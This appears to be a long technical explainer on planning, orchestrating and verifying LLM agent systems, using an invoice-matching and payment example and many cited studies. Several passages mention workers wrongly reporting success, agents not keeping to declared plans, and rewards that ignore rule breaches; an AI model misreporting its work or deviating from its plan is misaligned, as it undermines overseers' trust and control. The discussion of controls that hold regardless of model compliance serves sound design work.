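# Planning and orchestration of AI agents, and how their outputs can be verified

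## What an orchestration layer is

An orchestration layer is software that splits a large request into smaller jobs, assigns them to AI agents, passes results between the agents and determines when the work is finished. A language model usually controls it. In *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), a paper on training such systems, the orchestrator sets an intermediate objective, divides it into subtasks that may depend on one another, and assigns each one to an agent. A subtask runs once the ones it depends on have finished, so independent subtasks run at the same time. The orchestrator then merges the results and either starts another round or stops with an answer.

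Suppose a company asks such a system to match 400 supplier invoices to purchase orders, pay the ones that match, and report the exceptions. Accounts departments did this by hand long before AI. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the traditional procedure in federal agencies. Before any payment, staff compared the items, quantities, quality and unit prices across the order, the invoice and the receiving report, which records what arrived. They passed the result to a designated official who could be personally liable for a wrong payment. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires the same three-way comparison for goods that pass through the university's receiving department. GAO noted that the volume of transactions already made it virtually impossible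 for the responsible officers to review every invoice, so they had to rely on systems and controls.

A short program can check exactly whether the order number exists, whether quantity times unit price gives the total, and whether the ledger already holds a payment for that invoice. Other parts of this job need judgement, such as deciding whether "40 reams copier paper" on the invoice describes the "8 cartons office paper" on the order, or whether a freight charge that wasn't listed in advance is routine or a reason to hold the payment.

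The payments are hard to reverse. The Federal Reserve proposed that banks using FedNow, its instant-payment service, make money available to the recipient immediately after notice of settlement. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports that the Fed acknowledged in its final rule that the irrevocability of instant payments can be a problem for the industry. The company can correct a wrong line in the exceptions report the next morning, but it can only ask a supplier to return money. A payment is an *external effect*, a change outside the agent's memory, so restarting the agent does not undo it.

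### Models, harnesses and tools

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open an invoice or send a payment. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result before it chooses again. A *tool* is an operation that the model can request by name, such as reading a file, querying a database or submitting a payment. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also makes the harness responsible for when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop.

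*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one harness's loop in detail. The harness first sets up the model's instructions and list of tools. It then sends the conversation so far to the model, which replies with either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a tool request. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The harness then compresses the conversation if it has passed a length threshold, and sends it to the model again.

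In the invoice job, the model never touches the accounting system directly. It produces a request to pay, and the harness makes the payment, so a company can put controls between the two steps. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for the term: a loop, tools that can change something outside the model, active selection of what the model reads, and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies. A cap on the number of tool calls qualifies as such a control, but a log entry does not, because it leaves the course of the run unchanged. By the same test, a payment tool that rejects amounts above the order total qualifies, but an instruction to the model not to exceed that total does not, because the model may not follow it.

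A run's *trajectory* is the full record of its states, actions and observations, in order. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

### Planner, orchestrator, worker, verifier

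When many agents work on a task, they need different roles. The *planner* breaks the task into subtasks and produces a *task graph*, a set of subtasks linked by arrows that show which results each one needs, with no cycles. The *orchestrator* assigns the subtasks, collects the results and decides what happens next. A *worker* is an agent with one assigned subtask. In a *handoff*, one agent passes a result, an instruction or a responsibility to another. A *verifier* is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects a plan, a step or a finished task.

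The term "orchestrator" has no settled meaning. Macedo reserves it for a pipeline of fixed steps, while the multi-agent papers below use it for a component that chooses the next step based on the results so far.

For the invoice request, the planner might return a graph of steps: read the invoices in twenty batches of twenty, fetch the orders and receiving reports, compare them, look for duplicates, pay, and write the report. The batches can run in parallel, but no payment can start until the comparison and duplicate check for that invoice have finished. The orchestrator sends out twenty workers. One returns eighteen matches and two problems: an invoice with no order number and another that bills for 50 units when 45 arrived. The orchestrator sends the first problem to a new worker, with instructions to search the orders by supplier and date, and adds the second to the exceptions. A verifier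 checks the proposed matches and rejects one, which goes back for another attempt. Once the matches pass, a worker with access to the payment tool submits the payments, and another writes up the exceptions.

Real systems divide these roles differently. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the planner either marks a task as ready to execute or splits it into child tasks. A separate component writes each worker's instructions, and the orchestrator decides in each round whether to dispatch, wait or terminate. In *ODSA* (2026), a system that solves problems with many calls to one model, the orchestrator holds the running conversation but never attempts the problem. Its workers have no memory, and each receives the problem and one instruction and returns a candidate solution. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates choosing workers from planning, so an operator can add or remove workers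 without retraining the planner.

The two designs that include a verifier also give it different inputs. *ODSA* provides only the problem and the proposed solution, while *HTN-Orchestrate* adds the workers' supporting reports. The reports let a verifier trace where an answer came from, but they also expose it to the reasoning behind any mistake.

None of these roles requires a language model. *CyberNeuro* (2026), a workbench for brain-imaging and clinical data, uses a model to plan, but fixed code makes the binding checks on the plan and a dispatcher runs only the tool calls that pass. Its designers did not want a model's claim of success to count as evidence that a computation had taken place. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) finds that orchestrators for code-writing agents typically lack this separation: they establish that an agent followed the protocol and reached a declared end state,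 which does not verify that its output is correct.

### Writing down what counts as correct

Judging correctness requires a *specification*. For agents that act on the world, it has four parts: a goal condition that must be true at the end, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the system may take, and a budget. The one-sentence invoice request includes little of this. A full specification might read as follows, with invented figures for the budget.

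| Part | For the invoice task |
|---|---|
| Goal condition | For each of the 400 invoices, either the ledger shows one full payment or the exceptions report gives a reason for holding it, never both. The paid invoices are exactly those that agree with an open purchase order and, for goods, with the receiving report, on supplier, item, quantity and unit price. |
| Conditions throughout | No invoice ever has two payments. Money goes only to the bank account in the supplier's existing record. Total payments stay within the sum that a designated official has authorised. |
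| Allowed actions | Read invoices, orders, receiving reports, supplier records and the ledger; submit a payment for an invoice that has passed the match; write the exceptions report. Nothing else, so no editing of orders or supplier records. |
| Budget | Eight hours, 5,000 tool calls and $300 of model use. |

In symbols, let a run pass through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ by way of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, where action $a_t$ costs $c(a_t)$. The run meets the specification if

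$$G(s_n), \qquad H(s_t)\ \text{for every } t, \qquad a_t \in A(s_{t-1})\ \text{for every } t \geq 1, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} c(a_t) \leq B.$$

$G$ is the goal condition, $H$ the conditions that must hold throughout the run, $A(s)$ the actions allowed in state $s$, and $B$ the budget. With several budgets, as here, the last inequality applies to each. The allowed actions depend on the state because the system may pay an invoice only after the invoice has passed the match. $G$ applies only to the final state, while the other three apply to the whole run. If the system pays an invoice twice and then recovers the second payment, the books may end up right, but the run has still broken $H$.

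Engineers already write checks roughly like this. Anthropic's sample for a customer-refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, and keep the conversation to ten turns at most. The ticket must end as resolved and the refund as processed. Some company systems divide the parts between components. In *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a planning unit for loan underwriting assigns jobs such as data extraction and credit scoring, and a separate policy unit holds the rules for how agents may do them.

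### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that engineers of dependable computer systems use where everyday speech might just say "error". A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

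Suppose the tool that looks up purchase orders has a bug that makes it return cancelled orders along with open ones. This bug is a fault. If no invoice in the batch refers to a cancelled order, the fault stays dormant. If invoice 212 does, a worker records a false match, which is an error. The company has lost nothing yet, and a verifier that checks the order's status before payment can still remove the error. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system. If the payment goes out, the error becomes a failure because the system has violated its specification.

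Under the same definitions, a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The company's original request mentioned purchase orders but left out receiving reports. A system that followed the request exactly could pay for goods that never arrived, even if every component worked as its programmers intended.

### Where the idea comes from

The split between making a plan and supervising its execution is more than fifty years old. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced a planner for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The planner described each action by a precondition, a list of facts the action makes true and a list of facts it removes, and it searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*,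 Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) explain that PLANEX had to determine at every step whether the plan so far had produced the expected results, which part needed to run next, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world. In their imagined example, the robot sets out to push a box under a window and finds another box already there. PLANEX detects that the second box will serve and continues the execution.

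Orchestration in business software grew out of office work. By the mid-1990s vendors were selling workflow systems to insurers, banks and other paper-heavy organisations, and an industry coalition published a common model for them. Hollingsworth's *The Workflow Reference Model* divides the work into build time and run time. At build time, analysts turn a business process into a formal definition with steps and rules for moving between them. At run time, an engine reads that definition, schedules the steps and calls on the right person or program for each. Some of these systems already allowed changes to the definition while a process was running.

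Language models can plan without a formal description of their actions. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. A thought only adds to the text that the model reads at the next step. For questions answerable from Wikipedia, the model had three actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. The researchers then read samples of failed runs on one set of questions. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without acting, and for none when it could look things up. But reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures with lookups, against 16% without. The errors with lookups included runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. This kind of planning lacks the explicit account of each action's preconditions and effects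 that let Fikes and Nilsson's planner work out in advance what a plan would do.

### Who writes the steps

Current systems still draw on both older traditions, and the practical difference is who writes the sequence of steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) uses "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow code paths written by a programmer, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. A workflow can still contain many model calls. For example, one call might write an outline, code might check it, and a second call might write the document. When a model plans at run time, the subtasks depend on the request, so a programmer can't list them in advance. In coding, for instance, the number of files to edit depends on the change requested.

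*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) distinguishes designs by whether a programmer or a model determines the number of model calls. The two most common designs on one platform for multi-agent systems differ in this respect. In the router-worker design, a central agent passes each request to a suitable specialist, and the number of calls is fixed. In the orchestrator-worker design, a model decides how many calls to make.

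Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that works. Most of the invoice job needs little more than a fixed workflow, since every invoice goes through the same comparisons in the same order. Run-time planning is worth its extra cost for unusual cases, such as an invoice that covers parts of three orders or a credit note that cancels half of an earlier bill. A programmer can test the fixed workflow for weeks before the first payment, but a run-time plan doesn't exist until the run has started, so it can only be checked once the payment tool is already connected.

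## How a planner breaks a task into steps

Fikes and Nilsson's robot planner searched for a sequence of actions that would make a goal true. *Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning instead starts with an activity, such as paying an invoice, and splits it into smaller activities until the system can carry out each one directly. Similar splitting, or decomposition, now dominates planning for language-model agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, counts 162 works on decomposition, 11 on world models (learned simulations of what an action would do) and 9 on search.

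A *primitive task* corresponds to one action, with preconditions and effects as in STRIPS. A *compound task* must be split into subtasks, and a *method* is a recipe for splitting it. The method specifies the compound task, the conditions under which the recipe applies, the subtasks that replace the task, and any order among them. For example, if an invoice has an order number, one method for "settle this invoice" might be to fetch the order and the receiving report, compare them, and pay. If the number is missing, another method might be to find a likely order by supplier and date, then settle the invoice against that order.

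The second method contains the task it splits. Such recursion makes the formalism expressive but hard to compute with. HTN planning is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) analysed in *HTN Planning* how the difficulty changes with different restrictions on the networks. In *UMCP*, they also gave a planning procedure and proved it sound (every plan it returns is correct) and complete (it finds a plan if there is one).

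### Methods that people write

*SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes a classical hierarchical task network (HTN) planner that won an award at the 2002 International Planning Competition. In one example, the planner must deliver two packages with two trucks. It splits the job into two deliveries, then splits the first into dispatching truck 1, picking up the package and driving it to its destination. Dispatching includes a bookkeeping action that deletes the fact "truck 1 is available", so when the planner reaches the second delivery, only truck 2 meets the conditions. This works because SHOP2 plans steps in the order they will run, so it can compute the state of the world at each point. If a choice leads to a dead end, the planner backtracks and tries another method, which takes only computing time because no truck has moved yet.

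Methods usually encode an organisation's standard procedures, and that knowledge can sometimes cut planning time from exponential to polynomial. But somebody has to write a method for every task in every situation that may arise. If an invoice covers parts of three orders and the library has no method for that, a classical planner reports failure. People also make mistakes when they write methods, and a proof that the algorithm is sound doesn't rule these out. At the 2000 competition, SHOP2's predecessor returned wrong solutions in two domains because its team had described them incorrectly, and the judges disqualified it from both.

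### Asking a model for the missing method

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) keeps the hand-written library and calls ChatGPT only when the library has no usable method. In its delivery example, the planner can drive a package to the airport but has no method for the flight. It sends ChatGPT the task, the current state and the available actions, gets back a sequence of primitive tasks, and resumes ordinary planning.

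ChatGPT may propose a sequence that doesn't work, so ChatHTN adds a check after each split. The check is a dummy action with no effects, whose preconditions are the results the compound task should have produced. If the simulated package is not at the second airport after the proposed flight, the dummy action can't run and the planner abandons that branch. The researchers were surprised to find that plans could go wrong even when most of the splits came from carefully written methods, so they added the check after splits made by those methods as well. Any plan ChatHTN returns therefore achieves its task, at least in the planner's own model of the world. ChatHTN may also return no plan, even for a solvable problem. The same problem sometimes failed on one try and succeeded on the next, so each test allowed five tries.

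*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extended the system to turn each of ChatGPT's answers into a general method and reuse it. The extended system called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) uses a library written entirely by people and has a model write the code that ranks branches to decide which to explore first.

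All of these designs need a formal description of what each action does. A company could write one for payments, but web search is much harder to describe because a search is meant to find information the planner could not predict.

### HTN-Orchestrate, step by step

*HTN-Orchestrate*, from October 2026, keeps the hierarchy but drops both the library and the formal model of actions. A language model writes each split while the run is in progress. The plan is a network

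$$\mathcal{T} = (V, E_h, E_d),$$

where $V$ is the set of tasks, $E_h$ the parent-child edges and $E_d$ the dependency edges. A parent-child edge means that the child is part of the parent's work, and these edges determine which results the system later merges. A dependency edge $(u, v)$ joins two siblings and means that $v$ needs the result of $u$. Dependency edges may not form a cycle.

For example, question 193 of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, asks for the year in which a radio station began broadcasting. The clues lead from a 1993 supplement for a role-playing game to one of its authors, who published a children's book in 2015, and then to the author's father, who had a radio programme. The planner creates one task to identify the supplement and its authors, and a second task, which depends on the first, to follow the remaining clues.

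The system can act on a task $v$ once it is *ready*:

$$\text{Ready}(v) \iff \text{Ch}(v) = \varnothing \;\wedge\; v \text{ is pending} \;\wedge\; \forall u \in \text{Pred}(v),\ u \text{ is completed}.$$

A task is ready when it has no children yet, it has not started, and all its prerequisites have finished. At first the supplement search is ready and the author trail is not, so the planner does not split the trail yet. The search returns *Creative Campaigning* and four names: Tony Pryor, Tony Herring, Jonathan Tweet and Norm Ritchie. The planner then splits the author trail, and can include a step to find which of the four wrote a children's book in 2015. Jonathan Tweet did, and the book was *Grandmother Fish*. His father was Roald Tweet, the station was WVIK, and the answer is 1980.

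A task counts as completed when its workers have finished, even if they did not settle the question. If the first search had found only two of the four authors, the second task would still have started, with just those two names. The system records whether each result is resolved or still open, and it uses that record when it merges results or considers a new plan, but not to decide whether the next task can start.

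Work proceeds in waves. The planner first splits each ready task that still needs a decision or marks it for execution. All ready executable tasks then start together, each with its own orchestrator and up to three workers at a time. Planning resumes when every task in the wave has ended, so a task whose prerequisites finish early may still wait for the slowest task in the wave.

Results travel upward along the parent-child edges:

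$$y_v = \begin{cases} \text{Orchestrate}(v, C_v) & \text{if } v \text{ has no children,} \\ \text{Synthesize}(v, \{y_u : u \in \text{Ch}(v)\}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $y_v$ is the result of task $v$, and $C_v$ is the context its orchestrator receives: the original question, the task's objective and ancestors, and summaries of its prerequisites' results. A parent produces its result only after all its children have returned. The network cannot represent a task for which any one of several children would be enough.

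If execution fails, or if the findings suggest that the current plan can't lead to an answer, the system rebuilds the plan. It stops or finishes the work in progress and collects supported claims from complete and partial reports, with a verbatim quotation and a source for each claim. The planner uses this evidence and the original question to build a new network in which no task counts as done. Rebuilding can take many more worker runs. On Question 501, about the third song on a music blog's list, the first plan failed to find the blog post. The second added a search based on the blog's weekly feature, and the system named the right song after 72 worker runs. A version that could not rebuild its plan named the wrong song after 18 runs.

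Rebuilding a plan serves the same purpose as backtracking in SHOP2, except that the agent has already carried out part of the abandoned plan. In web research, that work has taken time and money. In the invoice job, it could have changed the ledger that the new plan starts from.

### How much the hierarchy adds

On all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, a single agent in a ReAct loop answered 73.93% correctly, an agent team 87.28% and HTN-Orchestrate 89.73%. All three used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent team has a main agent that splits the task, sends out other agents in parallel and merges their reports, but it keeps no explicit hierarchy or dependencies. Using a team added 13.35 points over the single agent, and the explicit network added another 2.45, or about 31 questions. HTN-Orchestrate had a larger lead on PRL-Bench, a set of 100 physics research problems, where it averaged 46.00% of the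 marking criteria, against 35.81% for the team and 36.13% for the single agent.

Apodex, a company that develops AI agents, supported the work. Four of the researchers worked on it as interns there. Apodex also built the agent team that served as the comparison.

To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers switched them off one at a time on 200 of the BrowseComp questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Correct answers | Only the full system correct | Only this version correct | Mean worker runs | Mean minutes |
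|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.0% | 184 | – | – | 23.2 | 58.0 |
| Whole plan made before any work | 90.5% | 181 | 8 | 5 | 24.8 | 67.7 |
| One agent for each executable task | 89.5% | 179 | 12 | 7 | 6.1 | 28.5 |
| No rebuilding | 89.5% | 179 | 9 | 4 | 19.0 | 46.5 |

These gaps are three to five questions, from one run of each version. The full system and the version that plans in advance had different results on 13 questions, which split 8 to 5. If a coin toss decided each one, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. The same calculation gives 36% and 27% for the other two versions. All three parts may help, but the ablations don't establish that any one of them does.

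There are other reasons to expect small effects. The planner split a task after seeing the results of its prerequisites on only 57 of the 200 questions. Rebuilding happened on 35 questions, and the full system answered 27 of those correctly. But the version without rebuilding missed only nine of the questions that the full system got right, so it must have answered at least 18 of the 27 correctly too.

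The differences in effort are clearer. Planning in advance raised the median time from about 25 minutes to 30. On question 193, both versions found the right year, but the advance plan had to include an independent search for children's authors with role-playing credits, then a task to reconcile the two lists. That version used 20 worker runs, compared with 15 for the other. The version with one agent per executable task got five fewer correct answers than the full system, but many users would accept that because it took half the time and used about a quarter of the worker runs.

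### Planning everything in advance

A large advantage of writing the full plan before the run is that a person or a program can inspect it before anything happens. The system can also identify immediately which parts can run in parallel. According to *The Horizon Gap*, this works only if the environment is predictable enough for a plan made at the start to hold later on. Matching invoices against orders meets that condition for most of the 400 invoices. Question 193 does not, because nobody can write the step "check these four authors" before the names are known.

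A plan written in advance also needs something to enforce it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that each wrote a plan and then acted in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in their input. A run counted as keeping to the plan if a rule-based check found the declared steps in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model and benchmark. For plans of more than ten steps, the range was 0% to 33%, though some of these percentages are based on few runs.

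When ordinary code enforced the structure, the success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Following the plan may not account for the whole gain, because the best mode on ALFWorld executed several candidate plans and kept the most promising run. That works in a game that can restart but is impossible with payments. The best mode varied by task and model, but on every benchmark, letting the model pick a mode did worse than always using the best single one.

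Fixed plans also take a lot of work to repair. According to *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), when a subtask fails, a fixed plan reruns every subtask downstream of it. The paper's design instead saves the validated results and retries only the failed subtask.

A revised plan can also break constraints that the old one met. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) tested this by revealing constraints one at a time as models planned. GPT-5 did best, at 67.75%, and most models scored below 45%. The models often broke constraints they had already been given. Newer models probably score higher, but a planner that revises its plan after learning of a missing receiving report still has to follow the spending limit.

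### Splitting only after a failure

Another option is to try the whole task first and split it only if that fails. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) does this recursively. A worker attempts the task, and if it reports failure, a planner writes a short plan, usually of three to five steps. The procedure then repeats for each step, down to a maximum depth. The planner also states whether all the steps must succeed in order (AND) or one is enough (OR). For example, "find a mug" can become "look on the countertop" OR "look in the cabinet".

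With GPT-3.5, splitting a task only when the worker fails at it beat both a ReAct agent and a plan made in advance by 28.3 percentage points on ALFWorld. On an online shopping task, it succeeded 44% of the time, against 32% for ReAct and 17% for the advance plan. Easy tasks skip the planning step, and the planner splits less when the worker is stronger. *ReAcTree* (2025) continues this line of work with explicit nodes for running subtasks in sequence, in parallel, or as fallbacks for one another.

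But the procedure depends on the worker's own report. Prasad and colleagues instructed the worker to output "task completed" or "task failed", and found that in their environments these reports closely matched the true outcome. If a worker wrongly reports success, the planner doesn't split the task, even though splitting it might have fixed the problem. A failed attempt can also do harm. For example, a worker that tries to settle a complicated invoice in one go may make a partial payment before it gives up, and the planner then has to work around that payment.

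### Training an orchestrator

The planners described so far rely on the planning ability a model already has. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, can train that ability directly. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct seven other models, most of them much larger. The Conductor writes three lists: the subtasks, the model assigned to each, and the earlier results each model may read. For a programming problem, it might assign one model to develop an algorithm and another, which can read the first model's answer, to implement it.

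The reward was 0 if a program could not parse the lists, 0.5 if the workflow ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a correct answer. Training used only 960 problems. On three benchmarks outside the training data, the Conductor averaged 61.93%, compared with 52.34% for its best single worker. It used about three steps on average, with more for hard coding problems than for factual questions. During training, it began to add verification steps.

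The Conductor writes the whole workflow before any worker starts. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a recursive version that can read the result and write a second workflow, which raised the average to 63.00%. The orchestrator also depends on the workers it was trained with. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a rival group adapted the method and trained a Conductor on one pool of six smaller models. Its score fell from 44.0% to 40.9% on a new pool, where the best single worker scored 40.8%. Nielsen and colleagues had tried to address this problem by training on random subsets of their pool, but they tested that version only with models from the original seven.

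### Planning without sight of the workers

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* avoids the dependence by hiding the workers from its planner. The planner first splits the task using only the request. A matching component then estimates how well the current pool could handle each subtask, based on the workers' results on a fixed set of test problems. It gives the planner six summary numbers that don't identify the workers. The planner uses these to choose between a single worker and arrangements such as a debate or a review, and the matching component picks the workers. The system scored 50.2% on the unseen pool and 51.5% on the original one.

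Most of that performance comes from the split itself. With the learned split and a single worker for every subtask, the system scored 50.4% with an average of 1.68 worker calls per task, which means the trained planner leaves many tasks whole. The debates and reviews added 1.1 points and raised the average to 5.35 calls. Planning without training lowered the score. The same planner scored 38.3% before training, and a larger off-the-shelf model in its place scored 36.6%, both below the 39.2% of the best worker on its own. Splitting a task as finely as possible is a separate strategy that needs its own error correction to work.

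A planner that knows nothing about its workers' tools can fail when workers differ in what they can do, not only in how well they do it. It might write the subtask "ask the warehouse whether the other five units arrived" when no worker can contact the warehouse. To avoid this, *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) arranges the tools in a tree, from broad functions down to single operations, and its planner explores the relevant branches before it splits a task. The planner reads a tool's exact inputs and preconditions only when a step is about to run, which keeps hundreds of irrelevant descriptions out of the model's input. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps, this raised the success rate by up to 40 percentage points over the methods tested against it. TaReD gives up some speed because it finishes each subtask before it starts the next, rather than running subtasks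 in parallel.

### Giving credit to a single decision

Long tasks also make an orchestrator harder to train. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) notes that feedback on a delegated job arrives only when the worker finishes, often after dozens of steps, and the reward for the whole task comes later still. If the final answer is wrong, the orchestrator may have split the task badly, or a worker may have made a mistake on a well-chosen subtask.

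Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, deal with this by branching. Their orchestrator plans one intermediate objective at a time. During training, the procedure takes a run, keeps its history up to some decision, makes that decision again, and reruns everything after it. Decisions that share a history are then directly comparable. If $k$ of the $n$ runs that follow a decision succeed, its performance reward is

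$$R = \Pr(\psi_1 > \psi_0), \qquad \psi_1 \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\, n-k+1), \qquad \psi_0 \sim \text{Beta}(1,\, n+1).$$

Here $\psi_1$ is the estimated success rate based on the observed runs, and $\psi_0$ is what the estimate would have been after $n$ straight failures. One success in one run gives 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, whereas a plain average would give 1 in both cases. Using the plain average lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Replacing the branches with ordinary independent runs lowered scores more. On research tasks, for instance, the average fell from 14.2% to 10.0%.

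The trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternative on each of seven benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and its performance per token of worker output was 1.16 to 1.59 times as high. It also stayed ahead when the researchers replaced its workers with GPT-5-mini without retraining the orchestrator. It reads a short profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools, so it depends less on having been trained with a particular model.

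This kind of training needs thousands of tasks with known answers (about 7,000 here) and an environment that can return to an earlier state and continue differently. A company would have to build a simulated ledger before it could train an orchestrator on invoices this way. It would also have to change the rewards. The Conductor's reward depends on the final answer and the format of the workflow, while Liu and colleagues add rewards for low cost and for well-formed, executable plans. Neither scheme scores whether required conditions hold throughout a run, so a run that paid an invoice twice and later recovered the money could still receive the full reward.

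## Assigning work and passing results between agents

Once a plan exists, the orchestrator chooses a worker for each ready subtask and writes that worker's input. In the invoice job, a worker comparing one batch needs twenty invoices, the matching orders and receiving reports, and the company's rule on freight charges. If the orchestrator leaves out the freight rule, the worker will probably apply a rule of its own.

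### Who holds the full picture

With a central orchestrator, every message passes through one component. Only that component has information about the whole task, and most of it comes as summaries. Details can be lost in the instructions it sends or the reports it receives. A hierarchy such as HTN-Orchestrate repeats this at every level, so a detail found three levels down must be kept through three merges to reach the top.

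Agents can also exchange results directly. In *AgentFugue* (2026), they share intermediate progress through a common hub while they work, whereas a planner-led pipeline combines results only at the end. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) goes further and assigns no jobs. Agents publish messages to a shared datastore and build on one another's, so if one fails, the group loses only that agent's findings. However, no agent has all the information, and a fact is lost if no agent reads the message that contains it. The lack of assignments also suits research better than payments, because agents may duplicate work. Duplication wastes a little money when two agents read the same web page, but it breaks the specification when they pay the same invoice.

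The trained groups in *Avalon-M1* (2026) settled on combining private messages between a hub and the other agents with public messages that agents across the group read.

A team of agents can overlook fewer established facts than a single agent, even though a single agent has no handoffs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents failed to use a fact they had already established. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents whose outputs a program joined together, 11.2% for agents that debated one another, and 8.3% for teams with a central orchestrator. An orchestrator that compares several reports can apparently recover facts that one agent would overlook. When workers under a central orchestrator could also message one another directly, misunderstandings and conflicts between agents rose from 1.8%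 to 12.4%.

### An event-driven orchestrator at SAP

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes an orchestrator from the business-software company SAP. It receives a stream of events, such as equipment alarms, scheduled jobs and user requests, and calls existing specialist agents. The test catalogue has 200 agents, including separate ones for validating invoices, detecting duplicates and executing payments.

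The planner can't usefully read 200 full agent descriptions at once, so it first reads a short summary of every agent, lists the information the task needs, and selects agents that might supply it. The system then loads full descriptions for those agents only, and the planner writes a task graph. The graph's edges set the order of work and carry instructions about what to pass along. Before anything runs, the system checks that the graph has no cycles, refers only to nodes that exist, has reachable starting points, and contains consistent dependencies.

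These checks cover only the graph's structure, so a bad plan can still pass them. To keep more work parallel, the planner's instructions allow a dependency only when an agent cannot start without a specific value from an earlier one. But a payment agent can start without any value from the duplicate check, so the planner could reasonably leave out that dependency and let the two run at the same time. Dhanyamraju and colleagues assign safety decisions to the specialist agents, so the payment agent itself would have to hold the payment until the duplicate check is done.

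The executor, a smaller and faster model, writes the message to each agent from the task and the earlier results. It cannot see the conversation history, so anything important from the conversation must already be in the graph or the earlier results. After each agent's response, the executor chooses one of three options. CONTINUE accepts the response, RETRY sends an amended request to the same agent, and INTERRUPT sends the problem to a replanner. In one test, an agent reports a machine's current condition but omits the failure forecast the user asked for. The right choice is RETRY, with a more specific question.

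The executor can also make only a set number of agent calls before execution pauses at a checkpoint. There, a component called the Task Manager can add new information to the task or switch to more urgent work. The replanner then decides whether to continue, edit the graph while keeping finished work, or search for different agents. An urgent event cannot interrupt a call in progress, so it must wait for the next checkpoint.

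For every incoming event, a model decides whether to create a task, merge the event into an existing one or ignore it, and assigns a priority. With the default settings, a formula then ranks the tasks:

$$\text{score} = p\left(1 + 0.1\max\left(0,\ \frac{a}{\bar a} - 1\right)\right) + 0.5\,d.$$

Here $p$ is 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high priority, $a$ is the task's age, $\bar a$ is the average age in the backlog, and $d$ is the fraction of the task's nodes already complete. The age term is meant to stop low-priority tasks from waiting forever, but it is too weak in a short backlog. An untouched low-priority task must be 21 times the average age to match a new high-priority one. In a backlog of $n$ tasks, no task can be more than $n$ times the average age, so with 20 tasks or fewer, a steady supply of high-priority events could keep the low-priority task waiting indefinitely unless an operator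 raises the age term's weight.

### How the SAP design performed

The researchers tested the design on 208 scenarios with 393 events and 1,051 expected agent calls. The agents were simulated and released information only when a request identified the right record, for example by order number. The researchers compared the design with a ReAct loop that could call the same agents, including in parallel. The table gives the average percentage of expected facts that appeared in the final answer.

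| Scenario type | Plan first, under 10 agents | ReAct, under 10 agents | Plan first, 200 agents | ReAct, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1–3 agents needed) | 91 | 96 | 36 | 54 |
| Parallel (4–8) | 95 | 92 | 52 | 52 |
| Complex (5–10) | 87 | 74 | 73 | 82 |
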